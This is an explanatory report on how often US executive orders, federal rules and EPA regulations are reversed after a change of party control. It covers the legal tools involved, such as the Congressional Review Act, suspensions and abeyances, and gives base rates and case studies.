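# How often regulations are reversed when political control changes, and what that implies for AI rules

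## What is a regulatory reversal, and how does a new administration carry one out?

A regulatory reversal happens when officials who have gained control of a policy repeal it, replace it, suspend it or stop applying it. In the United States, reversals usually follow a turnover, which is a change in the party that controls the presidency, a chamber of Congress, the leadership of an agency or a state government. The new officials inherit every policy still in force, from presidential instructions that a president can cancel with one signature to statutes that only Congress can amend. Which policies they undo, and how quickly, depends a good deal on the legal form their predecessors chose.

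The Mexico City policy, which restricts American foreign aid, has been reversed every time the presidency has changed parties since 1984. The Reagan administration announced it that year at a population conference in Mexico City. It required foreign non-governmental organisations that wanted American family-planning money to certify that they would not perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with funds from elsewhere. Bill Clinton rescinded the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Barack Obama rescinded it in 2009, Donald Trump restored and widened it in 2017, Joe Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025. According to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer that the health-policy research group KFF keeps up to date, the policy has applied in 23 of the past 42 years.

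Presidents did nearly all of this by memorandum, a signed instruction that needs no vote or public comment. The money at stake grew from $300–600 million a year at the start to almost $40 billion under the version that the State Department issued as three rules in January 2026. A rule normally takes longer to undo than a memorandum, but federal law exempts rules about grants from the ordinary procedure, so a future president may be able to undo these quickly.

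The Bush administration suspended a new drinking-water standard for arsenic but ultimately kept it. Clinton had adopted the standard three days before leaving office, as CBS News reported, cutting the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration justified the suspension by citing at least $200 million in new costs to local communities and doubts about the science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and drinking water, delayed the effective date by 60 days in March 2001 and then, according to WaterWorld's *EPA delays effective start of new arsenic drinking water rules*, until February 2002. Three expert panels reviewed the science, costs and benefits. On October 31, 2001, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman announced that the limit of 10 would stay, according to the agency's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History*. Water systems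 still had until January 2006 to meet it, as in the original rule, so the suspension had no practical effect on the standard.

Broadly defined, a reversal is the repeal, replacement, suspension or abandonment of a policy by those who later hold the power to change it. Reversals take four forms, which need to be counted separately. Formal repeal, the only full reversal, ends the policy's legal force, whether or not something replaces it. In a partial change, officials keep the policy but loosen or narrow it. A delay moves the policy's date without changing its text. Under non-enforcement, the text and date stay the same, but the agency stops bringing cases. The arsenic rule, for example, would be included in a count of suspensions but not in a count of repeals.

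### The ladder of instruments

Policies differ in how much work it takes to undo them. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Steps | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A new order | Same day |
| Guidance | The agency that issued it | A notice of withdrawal; no public comment | Days to weeks |
| Enforcement doctrine | The agency's head, or a majority of a commission | Dropping some cases, bringing others, rewriting policy statements | Weeks to a few years |
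| Consent order | The agency, or a judge where a court entered it | Reopening the order, then a decision or a ruling | Months |
| Rule | The agency; or Congress and the president, if the rule is recent | Proposal, public comment, final repeal | Two to three years; weeks through Congress |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A bill through both chambers, normally with 60 Senate votes | Years, if ever |

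An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it at will. Recent presidents have done this with the orders that govern rulemaking itself. Biden revoked Trump's first-term order on regulatory costs, and in 2023 he raised the threshold for a significant rule from $100 million a year to $200 million. When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's changes and told agencies to remove ten rules for each new one, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), which is written from a free-market perspective.

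Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads the law or means to use its powers. Agencies don't need public comment to issue it or, as the congressional attorneys Bowers and Sheffner explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021), to withdraw it. An enforcement doctrine is an agency's settled view of which conduct it will pursue and on what legal theory. It is less formal than guidance but harder to reverse, because it is embedded in pending cases, staff habits and court precedents as well as written documents.

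A consent order binds one firm, which accepted its terms to end a case. The firm seldom objects to being released, so the main obstacle to reversing consent orders is the work of reopening them one at a time. A rule binds everyone it covers and has the force of law. Agencies must repeal a rule by the same procedure they used to issue it, which is most of the reason rules are harder to reverse than consent orders and other lower-ranking actions. Statutes are harder still to reverse. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, although they held the House, the Senate and the presidency and had promised repeal for years.

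The ranking has one exception when the same party holds Congress and the presidency, because it can then overturn a rule only a few months old faster than a consent order.

### The first day: stop-work orders and withdrawals

Presidents who succeed the other party usually begin by ordering agencies to stop work on new rules. In *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), issued on January 20, 2025, and printed in the Federal Register, Trump ordered agencies not to propose or issue any rule until an official he had appointed approved it, with exceptions for emergencies and legal deadlines. His definition of "rule" included guidance and even early notices that might lead to a rule. A new administration can easily end unfinished proposals this way, because its officials need only stop working on them.

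In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to withdraw any unpublished rule they had sent to the Office of the Federal Register, the government's publisher of rules. The office posts a rule for public inspection two or three working days after receiving it and normally publishes it the day after that. Courts have generally let agencies withdraw a rule before publication without asking for public comment, unless a law requires them to publish it, because a rule has no legal effect until then. An agency that finishes a rule in an administration's last week therefore risks losing it.

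### Holding a finished rule off

An agency that wants more time can suspend a published rule by delaying its effective date or compliance deadlines. Courts treat this as an amendment, so the agency generally must first go through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and responding to them. Administrations have often tried to skip this process.

Suspending a rule before repealing it is attractive partly because of sunk costs, as Davis Noll and Revesz (2019) explain in *Regulation in Transition*. Once firms have bought the equipment a rule requires, repeal gives up the rule's benefits and saves little money. If the agency suspends the rule first, firms hold off spending, and a later repeal appears to save more. In 2018, the EPA proposed to rescind a rule on preventing chemical accidents that it had already suspended, and it credited the proposal with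 saving the full cost of compliance.

Suspensions can also end before a court rules on them. In July 2025 the EPA extended deadlines for methane controls on oil and gas sites through an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, before the agency collects public comments. Environmental groups sued, but in December the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one, and the court dismissed the challenge as moot. Operators had already had four months of relief by then.

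An abeyance is a court order that pauses a lawsuit, often while a new administration reconsiders the rule in dispute. The first Trump administration sought one in the case over the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, months after oral argument. The Supreme Court had already blocked the plan until the litigation ended, so pausing the case prolonged the block. Without such a block, the rule stays in force during the pause, but the pause still helps the agency avoid a ruling that the rule was lawful, which would make repeal harder to justify. A president can seek either a suspension or an abeyance without Congress, so both are useful when Congress is hostile.

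### Cancelling a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, Congress can cancel a rule without the agency's involvement. Each resolution targets a single rule and needs a simple majority in both chambers, with no 60-vote requirement in the Senate, and the president's signature. The rule then has no force, the earlier text takes effect again, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

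Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a rule only within 60 working days after an agency reports it. For rules from the final stretch of a session, called the look-back period, the 60 days start again in the next Congress. In 2017 that let Congress cancel rules dating back to mid-May 2016. Outside a transition the Act is close to useless against a president's own agencies, because the president will veto a resolution cancelling their rules. Davis Noll and Revesz rated it the most effective of the fast tools, largely because of its bar on similar rules. In 2025 Congress stretched the Act by cancelling a 2023 EPA decision that let California set its own truck standards, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the Act didn't cover such decisions.

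To repeal an older rule, an agency has to propose the repeal, take comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with an explanation that can survive a lawsuit. Davis Noll and Revesz estimate that preparing and finishing a rule takes two to three years or longer. The result can be a return to earlier text or a new rule. In 2019 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers repealed a 2015 definition of the waters that the Clean Water Act covers and restored the older text. In April 2020 they replaced that text with a narrower definition.

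Trump tried to shorten this route with the White House's *Memorandum on Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, issued on April 9, 2025. An order that February had given agencies 60 days to identify unlawful regulations. The memorandum listed ten Supreme Court decisions as the main tests and told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment. Trump relied on the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, which lets agencies skip comment when the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary where a Supreme Court ruling compels repeal. Officials who had flagged a rule but wanted to keep it had to send the White House a one-page explanation.

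The dispute over the memorandum is about who decides that a rule is unlawful. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) accept that an agency can skip comment once a court or Congress has struck a rule down in full, because the agency then has nothing left to decide. Under the memorandum, the agency itself would decide whether the rule is unlawful. Some of the ten tests are hardly legal questions. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025), the White House interprets one decision as requiring repeal of any rule whose public benefits do not justify its costs. Whether they do depends on evidence, which agencies collect through public comment. John Lewis, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, notes in *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush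 Deregulation* that a federal judge in Texas rejected a closely related theory in 2025 after finding no case that supported it.

Few agencies had adopted the theory by August 2026, though the White House pressed them again in October 2025 to do so. The best-known repeal of spring 2025 had an even weaker justification. The Energy Department removed its definition of a showerhead a week after Trump ordered it to, and gave his order as the reason. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the old limit.

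Agencies often skip public comment. Government auditors found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the administration, put the share at about 31% of final rules in the first half-year of Trump's second term. The two counts may use different methods, but they give no sign of a surge. The new practice is using the good cause exception to repeal rules based on the agency's own reading of the law.

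### Declining to defend, declining to enforce

When a predecessor's rule is already in court, the new administration can change sides and ask the judges to strike it down, but this works only if the court agrees. The EPA defended its 2024 standard for fine particles, a form of soot, through oral argument in December 2024. In November 2025 it told the court that the standard was unlawful and asked the judges to strike it down, which would have removed the rule without a proposal or public comments. The court upheld the standard, according to the *Deregulatory Resources* page of Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). Judges also turned down similar requests from the EPA over part of a drinking-water rule and from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

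An agency can stop enforcing a rule without anyone else's cooperation. It leaves the rule in place and brings no cases under it, often without an announcement, and courts rarely question a decision not to prosecute. Non-enforcement is also the weakest form of reversal, because the legal duty remains. The next officials can start enforcing the rule as soon as they take office, in some cases against conduct from the years when it went unenforced.

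### Who makes the decision at three agencies

A single administrator heads the EPA. The president can remove that person at any time, so the agency's direction can change as soon as a new or acting administrator takes over.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, decide by majority vote. Each has five seats by statute, with staggered terms of five years at the FCC and seven at the FTC, and no party may hold more than three. A new president can immediately name a chair from among the sitting members, and the chair directs the staff and sets the agenda. Repealing a rule still takes a majority, so a new administration may have to wait for a commissioner to leave and the Senate to confirm a replacement. The commissions have recently lost some of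 their independence from the president. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by executive order he put independent agencies such as the FCC under White House regulatory review for the first time.

### Out of how many?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class can greatly change the rate. Suppose an administration issues 12,000 rules in four years, 300 of them major (roughly, with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more). The next president campaigned against 20 of the rules, and the new administration repeals 30, of which 12 are major and 10 were campaign targets. The repeal rate is then 0.25% for all rules, 4% for major rules and 50% for campaign targets.

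| Reference class | Repealed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 30 of 12,000 | 0.25% |
| Major rules | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Rules the new president campaigned against | 10 of 20 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. The last is the most relevant to a firm worried about one notorious rule, but it is based on 20 cases, and people who compile such a list afterwards tend to remember the rules that were reversed.

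Actual reversal rates also depend on which rules and actions are counted. In Brookings' *Regulatory delay across administrations*, Trump's first-year delays covered 33 of the 470 significant rules from Obama's last year, or 7%. The rate was 20% for the 130 rules that Obama's agencies finished after December 1 and 2% for the rest, or 7 of 340. Congress cancelled another 14 Obama rules under the CRA, and if all 14 were among the 470, including them raises the total to 47 and the rate to 10%. The same study attributes 91% of Bush's first-year delays to rules from Cabinet departments, but we can't tell whether those rules were more likely to be delayed without knowing how many of the year's rules the departments wrote. All of these figures are mostly counts of delays, so they include rules like the arsenic standard, which the new administration ended up keeping.

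## How often are executive orders and federal rules undone after a change of party?

Presidents have left most executive orders in place, whoever signed them. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) checked nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 to see whether any president had formally revoked them. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those that close federal offices for a holiday, 74% had never been revoked.

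Even the remaining 26% overstates the effect of turnover. Presidents from the signer's own party made more than half of all revocations, and in about 29% of cases a president revoked an order he had signed himself. Presidents of the opposing party therefore revoked fewer than about 13 of every 100 orders, even though they often had decades to do so. By 2021, for example, seven Republican presidents had had the chance to revoke an order that Harry Truman signed in 1950.

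For planning, the more useful number is the chance that an order will be revoked during the next full presidential term. Lowande and Poznansky estimated it with a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome. Counting only that term excludes later cleanups of old orders, such as a mass revocation in 1986. On average, presidents revoked 11% of orders in the next term. The risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party. It was about 3 points higher when the signer's party had also controlled Congress, perhaps because such orders involved less compromise. A change of party thus raised the risk by roughly two-fifths, but more than five in six orders still survived the term.

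Part of the reason is that revoking an order often changes little in practice. Lowande and Poznansky classed an order as having a hard-to-undo outcome if the order itself gave up assets the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a particular purpose. One such order set aside land in Nevada for target practice. The bombing left the land good for few other uses, and the government later tested nuclear weapons there. An order that only creates a commission or asks for recommendations does not count, even if something permanent comes of it. By this test, 41% of orders had hard-to-undo outcomes.

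Presidents revoked 30% of the orders with changeable outcomes and 21% of the others. In the next-term model, which adjusts for political conditions, the gap was 6.6 points. A change of party also raised the risk of revocation mostly for the changeable orders, although the difference in this effect between the two groups was statistically uncertain. Donald Trump's border wall shows how an outcome can be hard to reverse. Joe Biden paused construction in 2021, but the miles already built are still there, and stopping the work meant cancelling contracts and changing the government's position in many court cases.

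The measure is limited because text-matching software classified 63% of the orders and the researchers assumed that agencies carried the orders out. A president can also ignore an order without revoking it, or revoke one after it has served its purpose. The long-run average may understate how often today's orders are revoked. Until the early 1950s, most orders made direct decisions about government property or staff, but only about one in five has done so since the Reagan years. Most modern orders start a policy process or change how agencies are managed, and presidents revoke these kinds of orders more often.

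Other researchers agree that most orders last, but disagree about how much party matters. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how long things last and what makes them end sooner. The study found that the political climate affected how long an order lasted. Lowande and Poznansky reproduced the main results, but found that small changes in the set-up of survival models changed the answers, so they preferred the simpler next-term test. The direction of the party effect is therefore better established than its size.

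James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee found that presidents who followed the other party reversed executive orders only slightly more often than those who followed their own, at an average of 7.8 a year against 7.1. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), they counted 4,244 orders from Truman to Barack Obama, of which later presidents had reversed 508, or 12%. The comparison is a weak test of whether presidents target the other party's orders, because the totals include reversals of orders signed by earlier presidents of their own party.

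All three studies stop before the two most recent turnovers, and presidents have revoked orders faster since then. According to Brookings, Trump revoked 11 of Obama's orders in his first year in office, about 4% of the 291 that the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) counts for 2009 to 2016. Biden revoked six of Trump's orders on rulemaking with a single order on his first day. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Most of these were executive orders, and Biden had signed about 160, so in one day Trump revoked a larger share than the 11% that presidents had historically revoked over a whole term.

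An executive order's age gave it little protection in 2025. Trump revoked Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). But he kept Bill Clinton's 1993 order under which the White House reviews agencies' rules. That order has now survived five changes of party.

### Rules from a president's last months

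Research on whether rules survive a change of president has focused mostly on "midnight rules", those issued in the months before a president leaves office. These are the easiest for a successor to reverse, and they have a reputation as a last-minute grab for policy. Jack Beermann tested that reputation in a 2012 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking* (2016), he found some strategic timing but concluded that most late rules finished work already under way or met court or statutory deadlines. Many were routine and contained no new policy.

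Beermann's conclusion helps explain why so many late rules survive, since a new administration has little reason to attack a rule that any administration would have issued. *After Midnight* (2005), a law-review note by Jason Loring and Liam Roth, tracked the late rules of George H.W. Bush and Clinton and found that the next administration amended a fair number of them but repealed few. Both transitions predate the aggressive use of fast tools, so the note is better evidence about the 1990s than about today.

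Few rules issued at the end of a presidency have large costs or benefits. According to Febrizio's *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022), Obama's agencies issued 864 rules between the 2016 election and the inauguration, of which 40 were economically significant. Trump's agencies issued 739 in the same period four years later, of which 48 were economically significant. If the next president had cancelled all the economically significant rules and no others, about 5% of Obama's late rules and 6% of Trump's would have been reversed.

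### When Congress changes hands and the president does not

A change in party control of Congress can also end a policy, particularly one that an agency has not finished. O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2007) uses data for 1983 to 2003 from the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list of rules that federal agencies report working on. Some agencies withdrew more proposed rules after control of Congress changed than after a new president took office. Cabinet departments as a group finished more rulemakings just after the 1994 election, when Clinton's party lost both chambers, than in his final three months.

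This is surprising because Congress does not direct the agencies' daily work. O'Connell concluded that legal scholars had paid too much attention to presidents and too little to Congress's oversight of agencies. New committee chairs can summon officials and cut budgets, which gives an agency reason to drop a proposal they dislike. But the pattern holds for only some agencies, and it concerns proposals rather than rules already in force. The data also include only one election, in 1994, in which a president's party lost both chambers at once.

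Withdrawing a proposal is also much easier than repealing a finished rule. In August 1992 Andrew Card, George H. W. Bush's transportation secretary, proposed to loosen the limits on how long truck drivers could go between breaks. The rule was still unfinished when Clinton took office, and his administration scrapped it within two weeks. Eight years later Card, by then George W. Bush's chief of staff, sent the memorandum that froze Clinton's unfinished rules.

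### The fast tools, transition by transition

The best series of comparable numbers covers the quick methods a new administration uses in its first months. Febrizio and Liu (2021), in *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century*, searched the Federal Register for final rules that delayed an earlier rule's effective or compliance date between January 20 and April 30 of each president's first year. Davis Noll and Revesz, in *Presidential Transitions*, a 2022 sequel to their earlier article, examined CRA cancellations and requests for abeyance. Febrizio counted the rules that agencies withdrew after the Office of the Federal Register had posted them for inspection but before it published them. These studies all predate 2025, so the last row of the table has only the CRA total.

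| Transition | CRA cancellations | Requests for abeyance | Suspensions in first 100 days | Posted rules withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, Clinton to Bush | 1 | Early in lawsuits only | 87 | – |
| 2009, Bush to Obama | 0 | Early in lawsuits only | 27 | – |
| 2017, Obama to Trump | 16 | Many late in lawsuits, 1 after oral argument | 107 | 14 of 157 |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | 3 | More than 30, at least 6 after oral argument | 43 | 3 of 86 |
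| 2025, Biden to Trump | 22 | – | – | – |

Suspensions are the most common tool but the weakest evidence of reversal. Febrizio and Liu did not trace how many delayed rules the new administration went on to change, and their 2017 total includes 30 EPA rules that the agency delayed in a single notice. For every 100 rules that the outgoing administration had published after the election, they found 9 suspensions in 2001, 3 in 2009, 13 in 2017 and 6 in 2021. These are ratios rather than the percentage of those rules that were suspended, because a president can also suspend a rule from before the election.

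Agencies withdrew 9% of posted rules in January 2017 and 3.5% in January 2021. Such withdrawals became harder in July 2022, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency must go through notice and comment to withdraw a rule that the Office of the Federal Register has already posted for inspection. The case concerned an Agriculture Department rule that Trump's officials had withdrawn in 2017. A new administration can still freely withdraw rules that the office has received but not posted, so the ruling protects a rule only for the last day or so before publication.

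Administrations have come to request abeyances, or pauses in litigation, at later stages of a lawsuit. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations generally asked before the parties had filed briefs, and never after briefing had finished. Trump's lawyers asked in many fully briefed cases, and in the Clean Power Plan case they asked after oral argument. Biden's lawyers made at least six requests after argument. Appeals courts refused at least four of the Biden administration's later requests, and in one of those cases the court ruled the next day. The Supreme Court granted three.

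The Biden administration also used the courts to undo Trump-era rules quickly. Judges in Illinois had struck down a Trump rule that made it harder for immigrants to gain residence if they might use public benefits. In March 2021 the new administration dropped the government's appeals, and less than a week later it removed the rule without public comment, saying it was only carrying out the court's decision. It also persuaded courts to strike down at least four Trump-era EPA actions by conceding that they were unlawful, in cases where nobody had intervened to defend them. None of these reversals would appear in a count of CRA cancellations or suspensions.

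### Dividing the cancellations by the eligible rules

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 22 agency actions in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined. By December 11, the total since 1996 was 42, of which Trump had signed 38, according to Ballotpedia (2025). *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the effort to widen the Act's reach showed no sign of slowing, so 22 is a minimum for the two-year Congress.

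The 22 included six plans and decisions about the use of federal land and three EPA decisions that let California set its own vehicle standards, none of which were rules in the ordinary sense. One of the land decisions, on a petroleum reserve in Alaska, dates from April 2022 in the American Action Forum's tracker, more than two years before the look-back period. Congress could still cancel it because the 60-day clock starts only when an agency reports an action, and agencies had not thought of land plans as rules they needed to report. If Congress keeps to that reading, it can cancel years of unreported decisions, which makes many more actions eligible than people assumed in 2017.

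That leaves 13 ordinary rules that Congress cancelled in 2025. Febrizio and Liu's counts of rules published between the election and the inauguration give a rough minimum for the number Congress could have cancelled, since the look-back period starts months before the election. Congress had cancelled 14 rules by May 2017, or 1.7% of the 841 published in that window after the 2016 election. In 2021 it cancelled 3 of 767, or 0.4%. If 767, the smallest total of the four transitions, is also used for 2025, the 13 ordinary rules come to 1.7%. The true rates are lower in every case.

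The losses also look small as a share of each presidency's major rules. Crews (2025), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025*, counts 675 major rules under Obama, 345 in Trump's first term and 464 under Biden. Even if every action Congress cancelled had been a major rule, which is certainly an overestimate, Obama would have lost about 2% of his major rules to the CRA, Trump 1% and Biden 5%.

### Why contested rules fare so much worse

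The cancellation rate is much higher among rules that the new majority tried to cancel. In 2017 members of Congress introduced resolutions against 34 rules, and Congress had cancelled 14 of them (41%) by May. In 2021 it cancelled three of the six rules targeted. The samples are small, and members choose rules they think they can cancel, so neither figure gives the odds for any rule that a party dislikes. On its first day, Biden's White House listed 104 environmental rules for review, 47 of them recent enough to cancel under the Act. Congress cancelled one environmental rule, on methane.

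Limited Senate time is much of the reason that Congress cancels fewer rules than a new majority wants to. Each resolution can take up to ten hours of debate, so the 34 rules targeted in 2017 could have taken 340 hours, in the same months that the Senate confirms a new president's appointees. In 2021 the Democrats held a tied Senate only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and they did not control the committees until February. They also had an impeachment trial and a pandemic relief bill to handle before the May 27 deadline. They left some rules to the agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, suspended for a year a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless officials reviewed them in time.

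Democrats also had a political reason to use the Act sparingly, since a party that wants more regulation has more to lose from the Act's bar on issuing similar rules later. Davis Noll and Revesz point out that this worry is misplaced when the cancelled rule is itself a rollback, because cancelling it restores the stricter earlier rule. All three rules cancelled in 2021 were rollbacks or close to it. But some Democrats thought any use of the Act would legitimise a bad law.

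Agencies face the same limit on a larger scale. Ordinary repeals are slow, and officials spend their staff's time on the rules that their voters and allies care about. The parties' disagreements about these rules are stable, so the same policies change repeatedly. Jimmy Carter replaced Richard Nixon's order on classified documents with one that favoured openness, Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's with one that allowed more secrecy, and Clinton replaced Reagan's. Pfiffner and Lee treat such cases as rare, because few executive orders set or change policy. For a contested major rule, the history of similar disputes at the same agency is therefore a better guide than the average over all rules.

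### Have reversals become more common since 2017?

Cancellations under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) have clearly become more common. Congress and the president cancelled one rule in the Act's first 20 years and 41 agency actions in the next nine. Party control explains a good deal of this, since Republican presidents signed 39 of the 42 resolutions and made 194 of the 264 suspensions that Febrizio and Liu found.

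Comparing each party with itself removes that effect, and use of the tools still rises. Republicans cancelled 1 rule under the CRA in 2001, 16 in the Congress of 2017–2018 and at least 22 in the current one, and their suspensions rose from 87 to 107. Democrats went from no cancellations to three, and from 27 suspensions to 43. Each party has had only two or three transitions, so a single unusual year could produce much of the trend. The year 2001 may have been unusual, because George W. Bush lost his Senate majority that June.

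Presidents can still block repeals with a veto. According to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, presidents had vetoed 17 repeal resolutions by December 2025, and none of the rules they targeted was repealed. Almost all of the increase in repeals since 2017 has come when one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

Davis Noll and Revesz argue that because both parties now use these tools, a one-term president has about two years to finish major policies safely, down from about three and a half. The CRA lets a new Congress overturn rules from roughly the previous half year. Lawsuits over a rule can last two years, so a new administration may be able to have the case held in abeyance. Many rules also set compliance dates years ahead, which a new administration can try to suspend. Biden's agencies seem to have planned for similar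 limits when they hurried to finish major rules by the spring of 2024. Most rules that a successor could act against quickly have survived, however.

The full effect of the 2025 turnover will take longer to measure because ordinary repeals are slow. The Trump administration repealed Biden's minimum staffing standards for nursing homes in 2025, according to Dobkin and colleagues. But its plans to cut the 2031 fuel-economy standard from 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.5 and to narrow the definition of waters protected by federal law were still proposals at the end of the year. A count made then would include the 22 CRA cancellations but miss both proposals.

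## How often has the Environmental Protection Agency reversed its major rules?

By December 2026 the EPA had repealed at least two of the ten rules whose White House review ended in April 2024, and the Trump administration had delayed, loosened or proposed to loosen at least five more. These ten rules were selected only by date, so the sample isn't skewed towards rules that were later reversed.

The group comes from *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz 2025). Until January 2025, Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviews significant rules, and he hurried priority rules through so that the next Congress could not easily cancel them. The office finished reviewing 81 significant final rules in April 2024. Under the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, it never finished more than 26 in the April of their last year. Ten of the 81 came from the EPA, and Revesz names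 eight of them.

| Rule | What has happened since | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon limits for power plants | EPA repealed most of it in September 2026 and proposed to repeal the rest | Repealed |
| Tighter mercury and toxic-metal limits for power plants | EPA repealed it in February 2026 | Repealed |
| Power-plant wastewater | EPA extended deadlines in December 2025 and proposed changes to one part in May 2026 | Delayed |
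| Coal ash at old disposal sites | EPA extended some deadlines in 2026 and proposed in April to rescind part of the rule | Delayed |
| Air pollution from copper smelters | Trump exempted some smelters for two years in October 2025 | Suspended for some plants |
| Procedures for judging chemical risks | EPA proposed a revision in September 2025 | Change proposed |
| Methylene chloride, a toxic solvent | EPA proposed in 2025 to give some laboratories 18 more months | Change proposed |
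| Two "forever chemicals" listed as hazardous substances | EPA announced in September 2025 that it would keep the listing | Kept |

Two repeals amount to 25% of the eight named rules and 20% of all ten. Both figures are minimums, because the two unnamed rules may also have been repealed and the last four entries in the table date from 2025. Adding the three other EPA priorities that Revesz names from early 2024 brings the total to three repeals in eleven named rules, or 27%. Of those three, the EPA has repealed the vehicle emission standards and tried to remove part of the drinking-water limits, and the soot standard survived in court.

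These rates belong at the high end of any range because the rules were priorities of a departing president, finished in his last year and opposed by his successor. On March 12, 2025, the EPA announced a list of rules it planned to roll back or revise. The White House reviewed 857 significant final rules during Biden's term, and few attracted that kind of attention. Government lawyers still defend some inherited rules. In August 2026 they won a case over a Biden-era air standard that protects wildlife and other parts of the environment, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*. The Center for Biological Diversity had argued that the EPA should have considered the effect on whooping cranes and other protected species.

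Both repeals and both delays in the table affect power plants, mainly coal plants, which Trump had promised to help. Well before the EPA repealed the 2024 mercury rule, Trump exempted nearly a third of the country's coal plants from it by proclamation, according to Mealey's report *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule* (2026). Environmental groups sued over the exemptions, and after the repeal the government told the court that the case was moot.

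The wastewater limits for power plants have changed under every administration since 2015, but none has repealed them outright. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program traces the changes in *Power Plant Effluent Limits*. Obama's EPA issued the limits in November 2015 to control arsenic, mercury and other toxic metals. Trump's EPA delayed major deadlines by two years in 2017, and a federal appeals court upheld the delay in 2019. The same court had already struck down two parts of the 2015 rule because the EPA had not required the best available technology. In 2020 the EPA extended the deadlines again and exempted plants that would close by 2028.

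Biden's EPA announced in 2021 that it would write stricter limits, but it kept enforcing the 2020 version until the new rule was ready nearly three years later. An appeals court refused to block the new rule in October 2024, then paused the case in February 2026 at the Trump administration's request. The EPA's pending proposal covers only leachate, the contaminated water that drains out of buried ash. The agency estimates that the proposal would save $446 million to $1.09 billion a year.

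### Four policies that keep changing

Four well-known EPA policies have changed far more often than the rules in the April 2024 group.

**Carbon limits for existing power plants.** No existing power plant has had to meet any of the federal carbon limits issued since 2015. Obama's Clean Power Plan, finished in August 2015, would have pushed states to replace coal power with gas and renewables. The Supreme Court blocked it in February 2016, before it took effect. Trump's EPA repealed it in June 2019 and replaced it with a weaker rule that asked only for efficiency improvements at coal plants. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both the repeal and the replacement on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office.

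Biden's EPA chose not to revive the Clean Power Plan. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency had never had the authority to shift generation the way the plan did. The EPA's 2024 rule therefore relied on equipment at the plants, chiefly to capture carbon dioxide. In October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to block the rule, but the EPA repealed most of it on September 14, 2026, more than three years before the first deadlines for coal plants.

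**Vehicle emission standards.** The EPA set its first greenhouse-gas standards for cars in 2010, for model years 2012 to 2016, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2012. That year the agency extended the standards to 2025. In April 2020 Trump's EPA reduced the yearly tightening from about 5% to about 1.5%. States and environmental groups sued, but the court paused the case after Biden took office and never ruled on the merits. Biden's EPA restored stricter standards in December 2021 and issued another set, for model years 2027 to 2032, in March 2024.

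In February 2026, Trump's EPA abolished every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onward, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Regulatory Reset*.

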